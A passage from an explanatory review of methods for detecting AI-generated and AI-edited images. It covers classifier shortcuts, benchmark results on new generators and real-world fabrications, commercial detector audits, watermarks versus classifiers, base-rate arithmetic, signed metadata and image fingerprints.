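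File format is a less obvious shortcut. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined GenImage, a popular collection in which the photographs are JPEG files and the generated pictures are uncompressed. Classifiers trained on it tended to label compressed generated pictures "real". Compression might have destroyed the traces of generation, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. One classifier had partly learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign that a picture was real. It recognised 80% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression.

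Classifiers trained on GenImage also used image size as a shortcut. The dataset's generated pictures come in a few fixed sizes, and the classifiers did worse on photographs that were the same size as the generated pictures in their training set.

Grommelt and colleagues then built a matched training set. They used photographs saved at one JPEG quality, compressed the generated pictures to the same quality, and chose photographs of similar size with the same mix of subjects. Although this left only 75,000 of about 320,000 training pictures, average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 72% to 83% for one type of network and from 74% to 86% for another. Unable to rely on differences in compression, size or subject, the networks apparently had to learn more about the effects of generation itself.

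Compressing training pictures at random, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the format bias but doesn't remove it. A photograph that was already a JPEG is compressed twice and a generated picture only once, and a network can learn to recognise the difference. The same problem may affect MAFDNet, because Ding and colleagues resaved all their pictures as JPEGs, and real pictures from the web have often been compressed before. They did pair generated pictures with real ones on similar topics. Guo and colleagues instead started with real pictures and used their captions as prompts for the generators.

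A shortcut can also distort the tests. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector seemed to improve when the pictures were more heavily compressed. About half of the improvement disappeared when the researchers saved all the pictures in the same format beforehand.

Real and generated training pictures match most closely when the generated ones are made from the real ones. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes B-Free, a method in which a generator reconstructs real photographs so that both versions show the same scene. Another method, DDA, also matches the two versions' frequencies. But developers can only remove the shortcuts they know about. Grommelt and colleagues point out that some generators, such as Stable Diffusion, add a watermark to their pictures. A classifier trained on those pictures might learn to recognise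 the watermark, and would then work poorly on pictures without one.

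## Where classifiers fail

Even a classifier that doesn't rely on any known shortcut can still fail in use, because the images it is given keep changing. New generators leave different traces, AI editors alter small parts of real photographs, and websites resize and recompress uploads.

### New generators

Ding and colleagues, who developed MAFDNet, also built AIGI-26, a benchmark of 253,200 images. Half are real, and half come from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026, including GPT-Image-2, Midjourney V7 and Google's Nano Banana 2. The researchers tested 15 published classifiers on these images, using the weights each classifier's developers had released.

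Fourteen of the 15 classifiers had accuracies between 47.6% and 55.4%, while guessing would give 50%. The other, IAPL, scored 38.8%. Most errors were generated images that the classifiers labeled real. Twelve classifiers flagged fewer than 12% of the generated images, and five flagged fewer than 1%. Ojha and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2023.

A lower threshold would not have helped much, because the 15 classifiers' scores barely separated generated images from real ones. None of the classifiers had an average precision above 59.2%, and random scores give about 50% when half the images are real.

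The same designs do very well on older pictures. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, NPR and a classifier called AIDE averaged about 97% accuracy on a collection that includes images from early diffusion models. On AIGI-26 they scored 51.8% and 49.7%, although the two tests may have used different released versions.

File format may explain part of the drop, because all the AIGI-26 images are JPEGs, which some classifiers have learned to treat as photographs. But Ding and colleagues used the highest quality setting, so the compression was light.

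They then retrained the classifiers on 12,660 AIGI-26 images, 5% of the collection, and tested them on the rest. They also tried the retrained versions on two outside collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37. The table shows seven of the classifiers, with all figures in per cent:

| Classifier | Generated images flagged, as released | Accuracy, as released | Accuracy, retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
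|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection | 9.4 | 52.8 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| UnivFD | 50.9 | 52.9 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| NPR | 5.4 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| AIDE | 0.1 | 49.7 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| LTD | 3.7 | 50.0 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 66.3 |
| IAPL | 39.1 | 38.8 | 82.8 | 59.6 | 66.8 |
| MAFDNet | – | – | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Retraining greatly improved most of the designs. Even CNNDetection, from 2019, reached 84.8%, so its failure as released came largely from its old training images rather than its design. A few others hardly improved, and one stayed at 55%.

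No classifier reached 70% on the outside collections. Unfamiliar generators can't be the whole reason, because GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 appear in both AIGI-26 and DailyBench. Many of the errors came from the real pictures, which were also unfamiliar. LTD wrongly flagged 24% of the real pictures in AIGI-26 but 90% of those in DailyBench. A company that retrains its classifier on new generators therefore also needs real pictures like those its users will check.

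### Good rankings and wrong answers

Some classifiers transfer better to new generators. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained FOX on generated images, almost all from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used Chameleon, a collection released in December 2024, to help choose the best version. On 14 generators released after Chameleon, FOX had a mean AUC of 93.4%, compared with 82.5% to 88.8% for four other classifiers they trained and selected the same way.

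AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. At an AUC of 93.4%, the real picture scores higher in about one pair out of 15.

Like average precision, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a classifier can have a high AUC and still give many wrong answers. FOX had an AUC of 90.0% on images from Adobe's Firefly, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 58.7%.

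A classifier with a high AUC can still miss many generated images at low false positive rates. If the scores of real and generated images form two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 93.4% detects about 42% of generated images at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 17% at a rate of 0.1%.

The average also hides large differences between generators. FOX had an AUC of 90.7% on GPT-Image-2 but only 53.6% on FLUX.2 Klein, a small open-weight model.

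A generator can be hard to detect for reasons other than its novelty. *REALIS* (2026) compares several groups of generators against the same real pictures, so any difference in AUC between groups comes from the generated pictures. Average AUC was about 86% for the ordinary test generators and about 75% for a group labelled "Expert". Within the ordinary groups, however, classifiers did not consistently do better on generators from their training set than on others. Some generators may leave weaker traces, in which case adding their pictures to the training set would help less than developers might hope.

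### Fabrications that people shared

Images taken straight from a generator are easier to collect than those that deceive people. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

Language models searched news sites, fact-checks and social media posts for candidate pictures, and people then checked the evidence for each one. They accepted a picture as AI-made if, for example, its creator had said so, an investigator had found the original photograph, or a fact-checker had reported a watermark. A false caption alone was not enough. The researchers didn't use classifiers to select pictures, because that could have favoured images that are easy or hard for classifiers.

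The 24 systems tested included 14 multimodal models. Six of these had extra training for detecting fakes, and eight were general-purpose models like those behind popular chatbots.

| Systems | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 visual classifiers, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| 6 specialised multimodal models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| 8 general-purpose multimodal models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
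| Gemini-3.8-Flash, the best system | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

The visual classifiers missed almost three-quarters of the fake images, and even Gemini missed two in five. Of the fake images, 37% passed as real with at least 18 of the 24 systems, and eight images passed with all 24.

The comparison somewhat favours the general-purpose models, because they were instructed to count AI editing and enhancement as fake, while many visual classifiers learn mainly from fully generated pictures.

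The largest drops were in two classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. One of them, PE-518, had an average balanced accuracy of 95.0% on eight older benchmarks but only 60.6% on WildAIGC-Bench. It missed far more AI-generated images, with recall falling from 92.7% to 22.8%, while its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. A new threshold could not have restored its accuracy, because its AUC fell from 98.6% to 56.6%.

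Training on pictures from WildRF, one of the eight benchmarks, probably inflated PE-518's older result a little. Damage from online sharing is unlikely to explain most of the fall from that result, because PE-518 still scored 90.7% on RRDataset, a benchmark with screenshots and rephotographed pictures. Text and buttons around the pictures don't explain it either, because PE-518 still found only about 25% of the 474 fabrications that needed no cropping.

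The remaining explanation is that these fabrications differ from those in earlier collections. Yu and colleagues point to a combination of photographic realism, small edits and quality lost through sharing. They note that earlier collections often took AI pictures from accounts and communities that publish such work openly. Those pictures may have been made to show what a generator can do, while someone faking a news photograph wants it to look ordinary.

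The average AI picture online is probably easier to detect than those in WildAIGC-Bench, which isn't a random sample. Fact-checkers tend to investigate pictures that have spread widely or convinced people, and the benchmark could include only cases with documented evidence. About 72% of its real photographs came from the websites of three broadcasters, so the false positive rates might be different for family snapshots or old scans.

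### Small changes to real photographs

For 20 of the edited pictures, Yu and colleagues also had the original photograph. They counted a pair as correct only if a system flagged the edit and accepted the original. Gemini-3.8-Flash got eight pairs right. No visual classifier got more than five, and PE-518 got none. On 17 of the pairs, most systems accepted both versions.

One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shop front. According to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, somebody submitted the altered photograph as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems classified both versions correctly. In another case, somebody edited a photograph of a Mumbai flyover to show a bus stuck where the lanes narrow, and 20 systems classified the edited picture as real.

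B-Free, the visual classifier with the highest balanced accuracy, scored the edit higher than the original in 13 of the 20 pairs, though it classified only four pairs correctly. It may have detected faint evidence of some of the edits. For each of those 13 pairs, some threshold could separate the edit from the original, but the threshold may need to differ between pairs. PE-518 scored the edit higher in only nine pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

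A local edit can leave most of a photograph unchanged, so any traces of generation may cover only a small area. Many classifiers don't analyze the whole picture at full resolution. One of those in the test, DRCT, analyzes only the central 224 by 224 pixels, about 5% of a 1,200-by-800 photograph, so it misses edits near the edge. PE-518 analyzes the whole picture but first shrinks it to 518 by 518 pixels, which would reduce an altered face in that photograph from 60 pixels wide to 26.

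Shrinking also makes fully generated pictures harder to detect. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, argue that shrinking an image permanently removes fine texture. Their classifier examines patches at their original size as well as a shrunken view of the whole image. They report that this design raised the lowest accuracy across ten unfamiliar generators from 70.3% to 85.3%. But processing every patch takes more computation, which matters to a platform that checks millions of uploads.

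### Screenshots, crops and compression

Ordinary processing can remove the traces a classifier needs, just as it can damage a watermark. MAFDNet is vulnerable to blur because it relies heavily on fine texture. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel lowered its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and a standard deviation of two pixels brought it close to chance.

Other classifiers have similar trouble with pictures that have been through real platforms and screens. B-Free detected 94% of the generated pictures in Synthbuster, a collection of diffusion-model output, but only 48% of those in RRDataset. AIDE's detection rate fell from 65% to 22%. The collections contain different pictures, so these drops could also have causes other than sharing. B-Free wrongly flagged only 4% of the real pictures in RRDataset, so its main problem was missing generated ones.

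Correcting for file format is difficult because a format can affect real and generated images differently. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) presents a detector that measures how processing shifts the scores of real images and then corrects for the shift. WebP, a compressed format that many websites use, shifts the scores of generated images less than those of real ones, so a correction based only on real images can't be right for both.

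A screenshot of a post adds captions, buttons and empty margins, which can make classifiers miss a fabricated image. Yu and colleagues compared results on the full file and a tight crop for 126 fabrications. Cropping raised the average recall of the visual classifiers by 5 percentage points, and AIDE's recall rose from 12% to 35%.

Cropping removes distracting material, but it also enlarges the picture within the frame. To separate the two effects, the researchers blurred the surroundings and kept the picture at its original size. PE-518 detected 16 of the 126 fabrications this way, compared with 13 in the untouched files and 18 after cropping. Both effects seem to matter, though the numbers are small and the blur adds an artificial edge.

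### When the model knows the story

Cropping had the opposite effect on the general-purpose multimodal models, lowering their average recall by 12.8 percentage points, because they had been using evidence outside the picture. Recall fell by 45 points on the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's visible mark, and text describing the claim. It rose by one point on the 35 posts where the crop removed neither.

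GPT-5.6-sol rejected a picture of a train because of the visible mark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. With the mark cropped off, the model accepted the picture as plausible news footage. It also flagged a post about a cricket final as doubtful because of the caption, then accepted the same pictures without the caption.

The models also use facts about the world. Kimi-K3's response to a fabricated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire cited irregular letters and flames, as well as the fact that the sign had not burned in the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. GPT-5.6-sol classified the same picture as real because the light and terrain looked right. In a picture of flooding at Disney World, Gemini detected that the layout didn't match the real park.

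Blur and compression barely affect this kind of evidence, since a viewer can recognise the Hollywood sign in a very poor copy. But the evidence is useful only if the picture shows something the model can check. A model is unlikely to have information about how an unfamiliar street looked this morning. Its training data may also have included the fabrications or articles debunking them, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

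Knowledge of an event doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. The researchers tested Gemini on 24 pairs of pictures, each with a fabrication and a real photograph of the same event, and it classified both correctly in only 12 pairs.

Multimodal models can also judge some pictures when knowledge of events is no help. *Beyond Generation* tested them on portraits of invented people. When GPT-5.2 saw one real and one generated portrait together, it picked out the generated one 82.5% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, people who check a picture online rarely have a matching real one to compare it with.

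### Retraining and commercial classifiers

Published classifiers go out of date partly because nobody maintains them. A company that sells a classifier has a reason to retrain it on pictures from each new generator, and some evidence suggests that Hive, a commercial service, does this. Hive predicts which generator made a picture, and in a test with GPT-Image-2 pictures, it predicted that model most often. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) takes this as a sign that Hive's training data already covered the new model.

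Commercial services also have weaknesses, as Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) found in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They tested five services on 15 authentic photographs related to the US-Iran war, from sources such as Reuters and The Associated Press, and used AI to make two edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by making a ship appear to sink.

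| Service | Authentic photographs flagged | Lightly edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 80% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 87% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% |

Sightengine and Hive never flagged an authentic photograph, but they missed more of the 15 heavy edits than the other three services did. Sightengine caught only five, while AI or Not caught all 15, ZeroGPT 14 and ScamAI 12.

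Some of this disagreement is about what counts as AI-generated. ScamAI's co-founder said the service deliberately flags real pictures that have had an AI filter applied. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images, and other models cover lighter edits. A user who sees only "AI-generated" can't tell which definition the service applied.

The audit was small and used each service's free or cheapest version. Even a service that made no mistakes on 15 authentic photographs could have an actual false positive rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Still, the results are more informative than the companies' advertised accuracy. ScamAI advertises 95.3% accuracy but wrongly flagged 40% of the authentic photographs.

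Using several services doesn't necessarily produce a clearer answer. At least one of the five disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures. Calling a picture fake whenever any system flags it doesn't help much either. Yu and colleagues tried this with every pairing of a visual classifier and a general-purpose multimodal model. Compared with using the multimodal model alone, it raised recall by a median of 9.4 percentage points but also raised the false positive rate by a median of 9.0 points.

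### Real pictures called fake

Photographs of wars and disasters often have qualities that can lead classifiers to mislabel them as AI-generated. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that unusual lighting, high contrast, blur, resizing and compression can all cause false positives. FOX has made similar errors. It misidentified motion blur in a real photograph of a cyclist, and grain in a dim, real photograph of a chef, as the overly smooth skin of a generated image.

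These errors can turn into public accusations. DIYPhotography's *This Is Why We Still Can’t Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* reports that some detectors flagged or questioned a real photograph from the Israel-Hamas conflict. 404 Media describes how one such verdict spread. After Israel's government posted a photograph on Twitter, Jackson Hinkle, a commentator with more than half a million followers, shared a screenshot in which the detector AI or Not labelled the photograph AI-generated.

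A classifier's error can also discredit real evidence against a rumour. During the Iran war in 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter false claims that a missile strike had killed or maimed him. Social media users ran it through Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated, and some cited this as proof that he was dead. The video was authentic, and comparisons with other pictures and videos of the café confirmed that the scene was real. According to Blachez and colleagues, a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly and misled the classifier.

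## The two methods compared and combined

Researchers usually compare watermarks with other watermarks and classifiers with other classifiers. In 2024, Guo and colleagues built ImageDetectBench to compare the two methods using the same pictures, edits and attackers.

### ImageDetectBench

The researchers assembled four datasets. Each paired 11,000 real pictures from a public collection with 11,000 pictures from one generator: Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3, DeepFloyd IF or Hunyuan-DiT. For each dataset, they trained three academic classifiers (FreqDetect, a version of UnivFD, and DE-FAKE) on 20,000 pictures and tested them on the other 2,000. DE-FAKE uses CLIP to encode both a picture and its caption. It is based on the idea that generated pictures match their captions more closely than photographs do, because photographs often contain details that the caption leaves out.

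The four watermarks were Tree-Ring, Stable Signature, StegaStamp and Smoothed StegaStamp. Smoothed StegaStamp uses StegaStamp's networks but decodes 100 copies of each picture, each with different random noise, and takes the median result. Tree-Ring and Stable Signature worked only with Stable Diffusion, so their accuracy figures cover one dataset. The other figures are averages over all four datasets.

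| Detector | Method | Accuracy on unedited pictures | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | Watermark | 100% | 6.7 ms |
| Smoothed StegaStamp | Watermark | 100% | 6.8 ms |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark | 100% | 2,170 ms |
| Stable Signature | Watermark | 99% | 13.9 ms |
| DE-FAKE | Classifier | 96.5% | 324 ms |
| UnivFD | Classifier | 95.8% | 6.5 ms |
| FreqDetect | Classifier | 81.5% | 0.7 ms |

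The watermarks outperformed the classifiers even though the classifiers had the advantage of being tested on pictures from the same sources as their training pictures. When the researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, its accuracy was on average 29% lower. After training on the DeepFloyd IF dataset, for example, UnivFD was 99% accurate on that dataset but only 58% accurate on the DALL·E 3 dataset. StegaStamp was 100% accurate on all four datasets, although the researchers had trained it only on a separate set of photographs.

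Neither watermarks nor classifiers were always faster, because speed depended on the design. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that people post about 3,000 pictures a second on X. To keep up, a platform would need about 20 graphics processors like theirs for the StegaStamp watermark, 970 for the DE-FAKE classifier and 6,500 for the Tree-Ring watermark.

JPEG compression widened the accuracy gap. At a quality of 40, Smoothed StegaStamp was still 100% accurate on the Stable Diffusion dataset, while DE-FAKE, the best classifier, fell to 88%. But accuracy also varied widely among watermarks. At a quality of 20, Smoothed StegaStamp scored 99%, Tree-Ring 88% and Stable Signature 72%.

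The eight everyday edits in ImageDetectBench didn't include cropping, rotation or mirroring. In Google's later comparison, StegaStamp's decoder found only about a quarter of its marks after such edits. StegaStamp would therefore probably do worse on social media, where people often crop pictures, than it did in ImageDetectBench.

Guo and colleagues also tested two commercial classifiers, Hive and Illuminarty, on 100 generated and 100 real pictures. Hive classified all 200 correctly. With random noise added, it missed 23 of the generated pictures, and its accuracy fell to 88%. Illuminarty's accuracy fell from 80% to 57%, while the StegaStamp watermark's stayed at 100%. This was a harsh test of Hive, because the noise had a standard deviation of about 51 grey levels on the 0–255 scale, far more than in most shared pictures.

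None of the detectors tested could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Changing pixels by at most 1% of the brightness range, about 2.5 grey levels, was enough to hide every generated picture. Half that change made every real picture test positive. (The researchers left Tree-Ring out of this test because attacking it took too much memory.)

Attackers who could only submit pictures and see the results did much worse against the watermarks. With up to 10,000 queries per picture, one attack almost never produced a false watermark, but it made DE-FAKE miss more than 20% of generated pictures. But Guo and colleagues didn't try copying a watermark from one picture to another, which can work without any queries.

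### The effect of coverage

ImageDetectBench assumes that every generated picture carries a watermark. If only 40% did, a perfect decoder would still classify every real picture correctly but would detect only 40% of the generated ones. Its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each would be 70%, well below DE-FAKE's 96.5%.

For coverage $c$, a perfect decoder's accuracy in such a test is $(1+c)/2$, so it needs 93% coverage to match DE-FAKE on familiar pictures. When DE-FAKE was trained on the Stable Diffusion dataset and tested on the DALL·E 3 one, its accuracy was only 67%, which a perfect decoder could match with 34% coverage. Which method is better therefore depends on how many generators watermark their pictures and how well the classifier's training data matches the pictures it has to classify.

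Guo and colleagues recommend watermarks where both methods are applicable. They accept that unmarked pictures still require classifiers.

### A newer test on pictures from X

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, a 2026 paper by Junade Ali of the Alan Turing Institute, reports a test in which coverage was low. The AI-generated pictures were posted on X in the week after OpenAI launched GPT-Image-2 in April. The real pictures were photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Query limits restricted the full comparison to 200 pictures of each kind.

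Ali compared OpenAI's SynthID checker with Hive and three openly available classifiers. Two of these use SigLIP2, a general image encoder similar to CLIP.

| Detector | Generated pictures found | Real pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SynthID checker | 18% | 0% |
| Hive | 84% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 classifier | 84.5% | 19% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combined | 79.5% | 11% |
| Community Forensics | 9.5% | 0% |

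The SynthID checker missed most of the generated pictures because OpenAI had only just started adding the watermark. It found no watermark in the 145 pictures posted by 24 April, but found one in 36 (65%) of the 55 posted later.

Even the 65% doesn't measure the decoder's reliability, because someone might have made a picture days before posting it or used a different generator. X had stripped the Content Credentials that could have confirmed where the pictures came from, so Ali couldn't tell a picture that never had a mark from one that had lost it.

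SynthID produced no false positives on 200 photographs, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a very low rate. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

### Ten thousand pictures

Balanced tests like these don't show how often a flag would be wrong on a website where most pictures are real. Suppose a website checks 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are AI-made, and 400 of the AI-made pictures carry a watermark its decoder can read. Assume the decoder has the rates Gowal and colleagues measured for SynthID-O under everyday edits, so it finds 99.98% of watermarks and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

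Assume also that the classifier finds 60% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags 1.57% of real ones. Yu and colleagues measured these rates for Gemini-3.8-Flash, a general-purpose multimodal model and the best system they tested on fabrications from the internet. The two methods' rates come from very different pictures, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show which method is better.

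The decoder correctly flags about 400 pictures and wrongly flags 9, while the classifier correctly flags 600 and wrongly flags 141. The classifier finds about 50% more AI-generated pictures, but about one in five of its flags is wrong, compared with one in 45 for the decoder.

The share of flags that are correct, called the *positive predictive value*, is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

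Here $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ is recall over all AI-made pictures and $F$ is the false positive rate. For the decoder, $R$ is coverage times the true positive rate, or about 40%. The table gives the result for three base rates and also includes B-Free, the best visual classifier in Yu and colleagues' test. B-Free found 36.3% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 3.13% of the real pictures.

| Share of pictures that are AI-made | Correct flags, watermark decoder | Correct flags, Gemini-3.8-Flash | Correct flags, B-Free |
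|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 81% | 56% |
| 1% | 80% | 28% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 4% | 1% |

A classifier with a much higher recall would still have this problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that finds 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 1% of all items are synthetic, only about 48% of its flags are correct. Reducing false positives would help more. If the classifier in the 10,000-picture example kept its 60% recall but wrongly flagged only 0.15% of real pictures, 80% of its flags would be correct, the same as for the decoder.

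A watermark decoder can also raise too many false alarms if its developers choose a poor test for the watermark. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested TrustMark's error-correcting detector. Depending on the version, it reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. At those rates, it would falsely flag between 531 and 1,377 of the website's 9,000 real pictures. The researchers advise services to check for the expected payload instead of accepting any message the detector can decode.

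### What a missing mark implies

If the decoder finds no watermark, the picture is less likely to be AI-made, but only slightly. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{no mark})=\frac{\pi(1-R)}{\pi(1-R)+(1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

With a base rate of 10% and the decoder's rates, this is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.60008}{0.1\times0.60008+0.9\times0.999}\approx 6.3\%$$

The decoder finds no mark in about 9,591 of the website's pictures, and 600 of those are AI-made. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a picture is AI-made only from 10% to about 6.3%. The probability would fall to about 1.1% if coverage were 90%, but only to 8.2% if coverage were 20%, as it might be among deceptive pictures.

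A classifier can add evidence about the pictures without a mark. If its errors are independent of the watermark, it flags 60% of the 600 unmarked AI-made pictures, which is 360, and 1.57% of the 8,991 real ones, which is 141. The probability that a flagged picture without a mark is AI-made is then 360/501, or about 72%. The table shows all four combinations:

| Watermark | Classifier | AI-made pictures | Real pictures | Chance of AI at a 10% base rate | Chance of AI at a 1% base rate |
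|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Flagged | 240 | 0 | 99.9% | 99% |
| Found | Not flagged | 160 | 9 | 95% | 62% |
| Not found | Flagged | 360 | 141 | 72% | 19% |
| Not found | Not flagged | 240 | 8,850 | 2.6% | 0.2% |

The picture counts assume a 10% base rate. If the decoder finds a mark but the classifier doesn't flag the picture, the mark should usually carry more weight, because the classifier misses two in five AI-made pictures. But at a 1% base rate, such a picture has only a 62% chance of being AI-made. None of these figures account for forged watermarks, which would make a detected mark less convincing.

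### When errors are related

The 72% figure assumes the classifier finds marked and unmarked AI-made pictures equally well. Suppose it was trained mostly on output from the big companies that add watermarks, and flags 80% of marked pictures but only 47% of unmarked ones. Its overall recall is still 60%, but the chance that a flagged picture without a mark is AI-made falls from 72% to about 66%.

A watermark might instead make generated pictures harder for a classifier to spot. *Beyond Generation* suggests this is one reason Gemini was less accurate on pictures with an intact SynthID mark, but the way the researchers disrupted the mark could also explain the difference.

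There is better evidence on whether different classifiers make the same mistakes. Gemini missed 240 of Yu and colleagues' 600 fabrications. B-Free caught 79 (33%) of those 240 and 39% of the ones Gemini caught. These rates are similar, so the two systems' misses were close to independent. For 96 of the 600, however, at least three-quarters of the systems in each of the three groups (visual classifiers, specialised multimodal models and general-purpose ones) labelled the image real.

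Classifiers' false alarms can overlap more than they would if their errors were independent. In Ali's larger set of 2,000 real photographs, the SigLIP2 classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% and the combined SigLIP2 and DINOv2 classifier 5.5%. If the errors of these two classifiers and Community Forensics were independent, about 19 photographs should have received two or more false flags, but 33 did. One reason may be that the first two classifiers share the SigLIP2 encoder.

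Ali also tested how many of the five detectors should agree before a picture counts as AI-generated:

| Detectors that must agree | Generated pictures found | Real pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 28% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three | 69% | 0% |

SynthID never found a generated picture that all the classifiers had missed. But counting it as an extra vote raised the number found from 178 to 183 when two detectors had to agree and from 127 to 138 when three did, with no additional false positives.

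Requiring two detectors to agree gave 94.8% accuracy, compared with 92% for Hive. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but the rule wrongly flagged four real photographs while Hive flagged none. If 1% of images were AI-generated, a 2% false positive rate would make about two-thirds of the rule's flags wrong. Ali leaves to later work a comparison between the rule and a single classifier with a stricter threshold.

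### Adding signed metadata

Content Credentials can describe the history of a genuine photograph, which neither a watermark decoder nor a classifier can do. They can also show how much of a picture has been changed by AI.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes how someone could discredit a real photograph by making a trivial change to it with an AI editor, which correctly adds a watermark and a signed record. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports that AI generated or modified the picture. If the checker also reads the record, it can show a small copy of the original and highlight the edited area, so viewers can see that the change is trivial.

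The Microsoft researchers listed 60 possible combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and stored fingerprints. Only 20 of them justify high confidence in a picture's recorded history, and these come down to two situations:

- The file carries a valid signed record, and its content matches the hash in that record.
- The file has lost its record, but a watermark leads to a stored copy, and the file's content matches the hash in that copy.

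Both situations require an unaltered picture, because the hash no longer matches once a website compresses or resizes the picture. A watermark can therefore restore full confidence if someone has only deleted the metadata, but not if they have taken a screenshot. The mark in a screenshot can still lead an investigator to the stored record. Young and colleagues would avoid showing such lower-confidence results to the public, or at least distinguish them clearly from full-confidence ones.

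Their standard, that a file must be exactly what the signer signed, is stricter than many users need. A SynthID mark in a compressed copy doesn't meet that standard, but it is still useful evidence.

A valid signature on an image's record proves only that someone used a trusted key. An attacker could take a screenshot of a generated picture and use a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. Checkers would accept the false record until somebody reported the theft and removed the certificate from the list of trusted signers. Young and colleagues consider signing on ordinary personal computers especially risky, because the owner can alter the software that creates the record.

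### Searching for stored fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a short code that a program calculates from a picture's content, without changing the picture. For example, Meta's PDQ shrinks a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values, measures its coarse patterns with the transform that JPEG uses, and reduces the result to 256 bits. A lightly edited copy usually gives nearly the same bits. To find a match, a program searches a registry for a code that differs in at most a few bits.

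If a company stores a fingerprint of every picture its generator makes, it may recognise a copy even after someone has removed the watermark. News organisations could also store fingerprints of known fakes and original photographs. But a search can find only pictures whose fingerprints are stored, so it can't distinguish a fake from a real photograph when neither has been registered.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested image fingerprints with registries of up to 98,985 pictures. They set the thresholds so that two different pictures would match by accident in one of ten million comparisons. The best method found 75.5% of altered copies, but its training data was licensed only for non-commercial use. DINOv2, the best method that a company could freely use, found 65.0%.

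One accidental match in ten million comparisons sounds rare, but a search makes one comparison for every picture in the registry. If the comparisons are independent, the risk grows quickly:

| Pictures in the registry | Chance of at least one accidental match per search |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |

Google has put SynthID in more than 180 billion items. Each search of a registry that size would produce about 18,000 accidental matches, so a company would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more altered copies. In practice, accidental matches also tend to involve similar pictures, and near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of them in this test.

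A person therefore needs to look at both pictures before relying on a match. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* recommends fingerprints for this kind of manual investigation.

Watermarks and fingerprints often fail on different copies, so using both helps. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tried both on the same attacked images, at least one worked on 69% of the copies. A company that uses both should calculate the fingerprint after it adds the watermark. Adding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint, which follows an international standard, so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals.

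### A decision order for a platform

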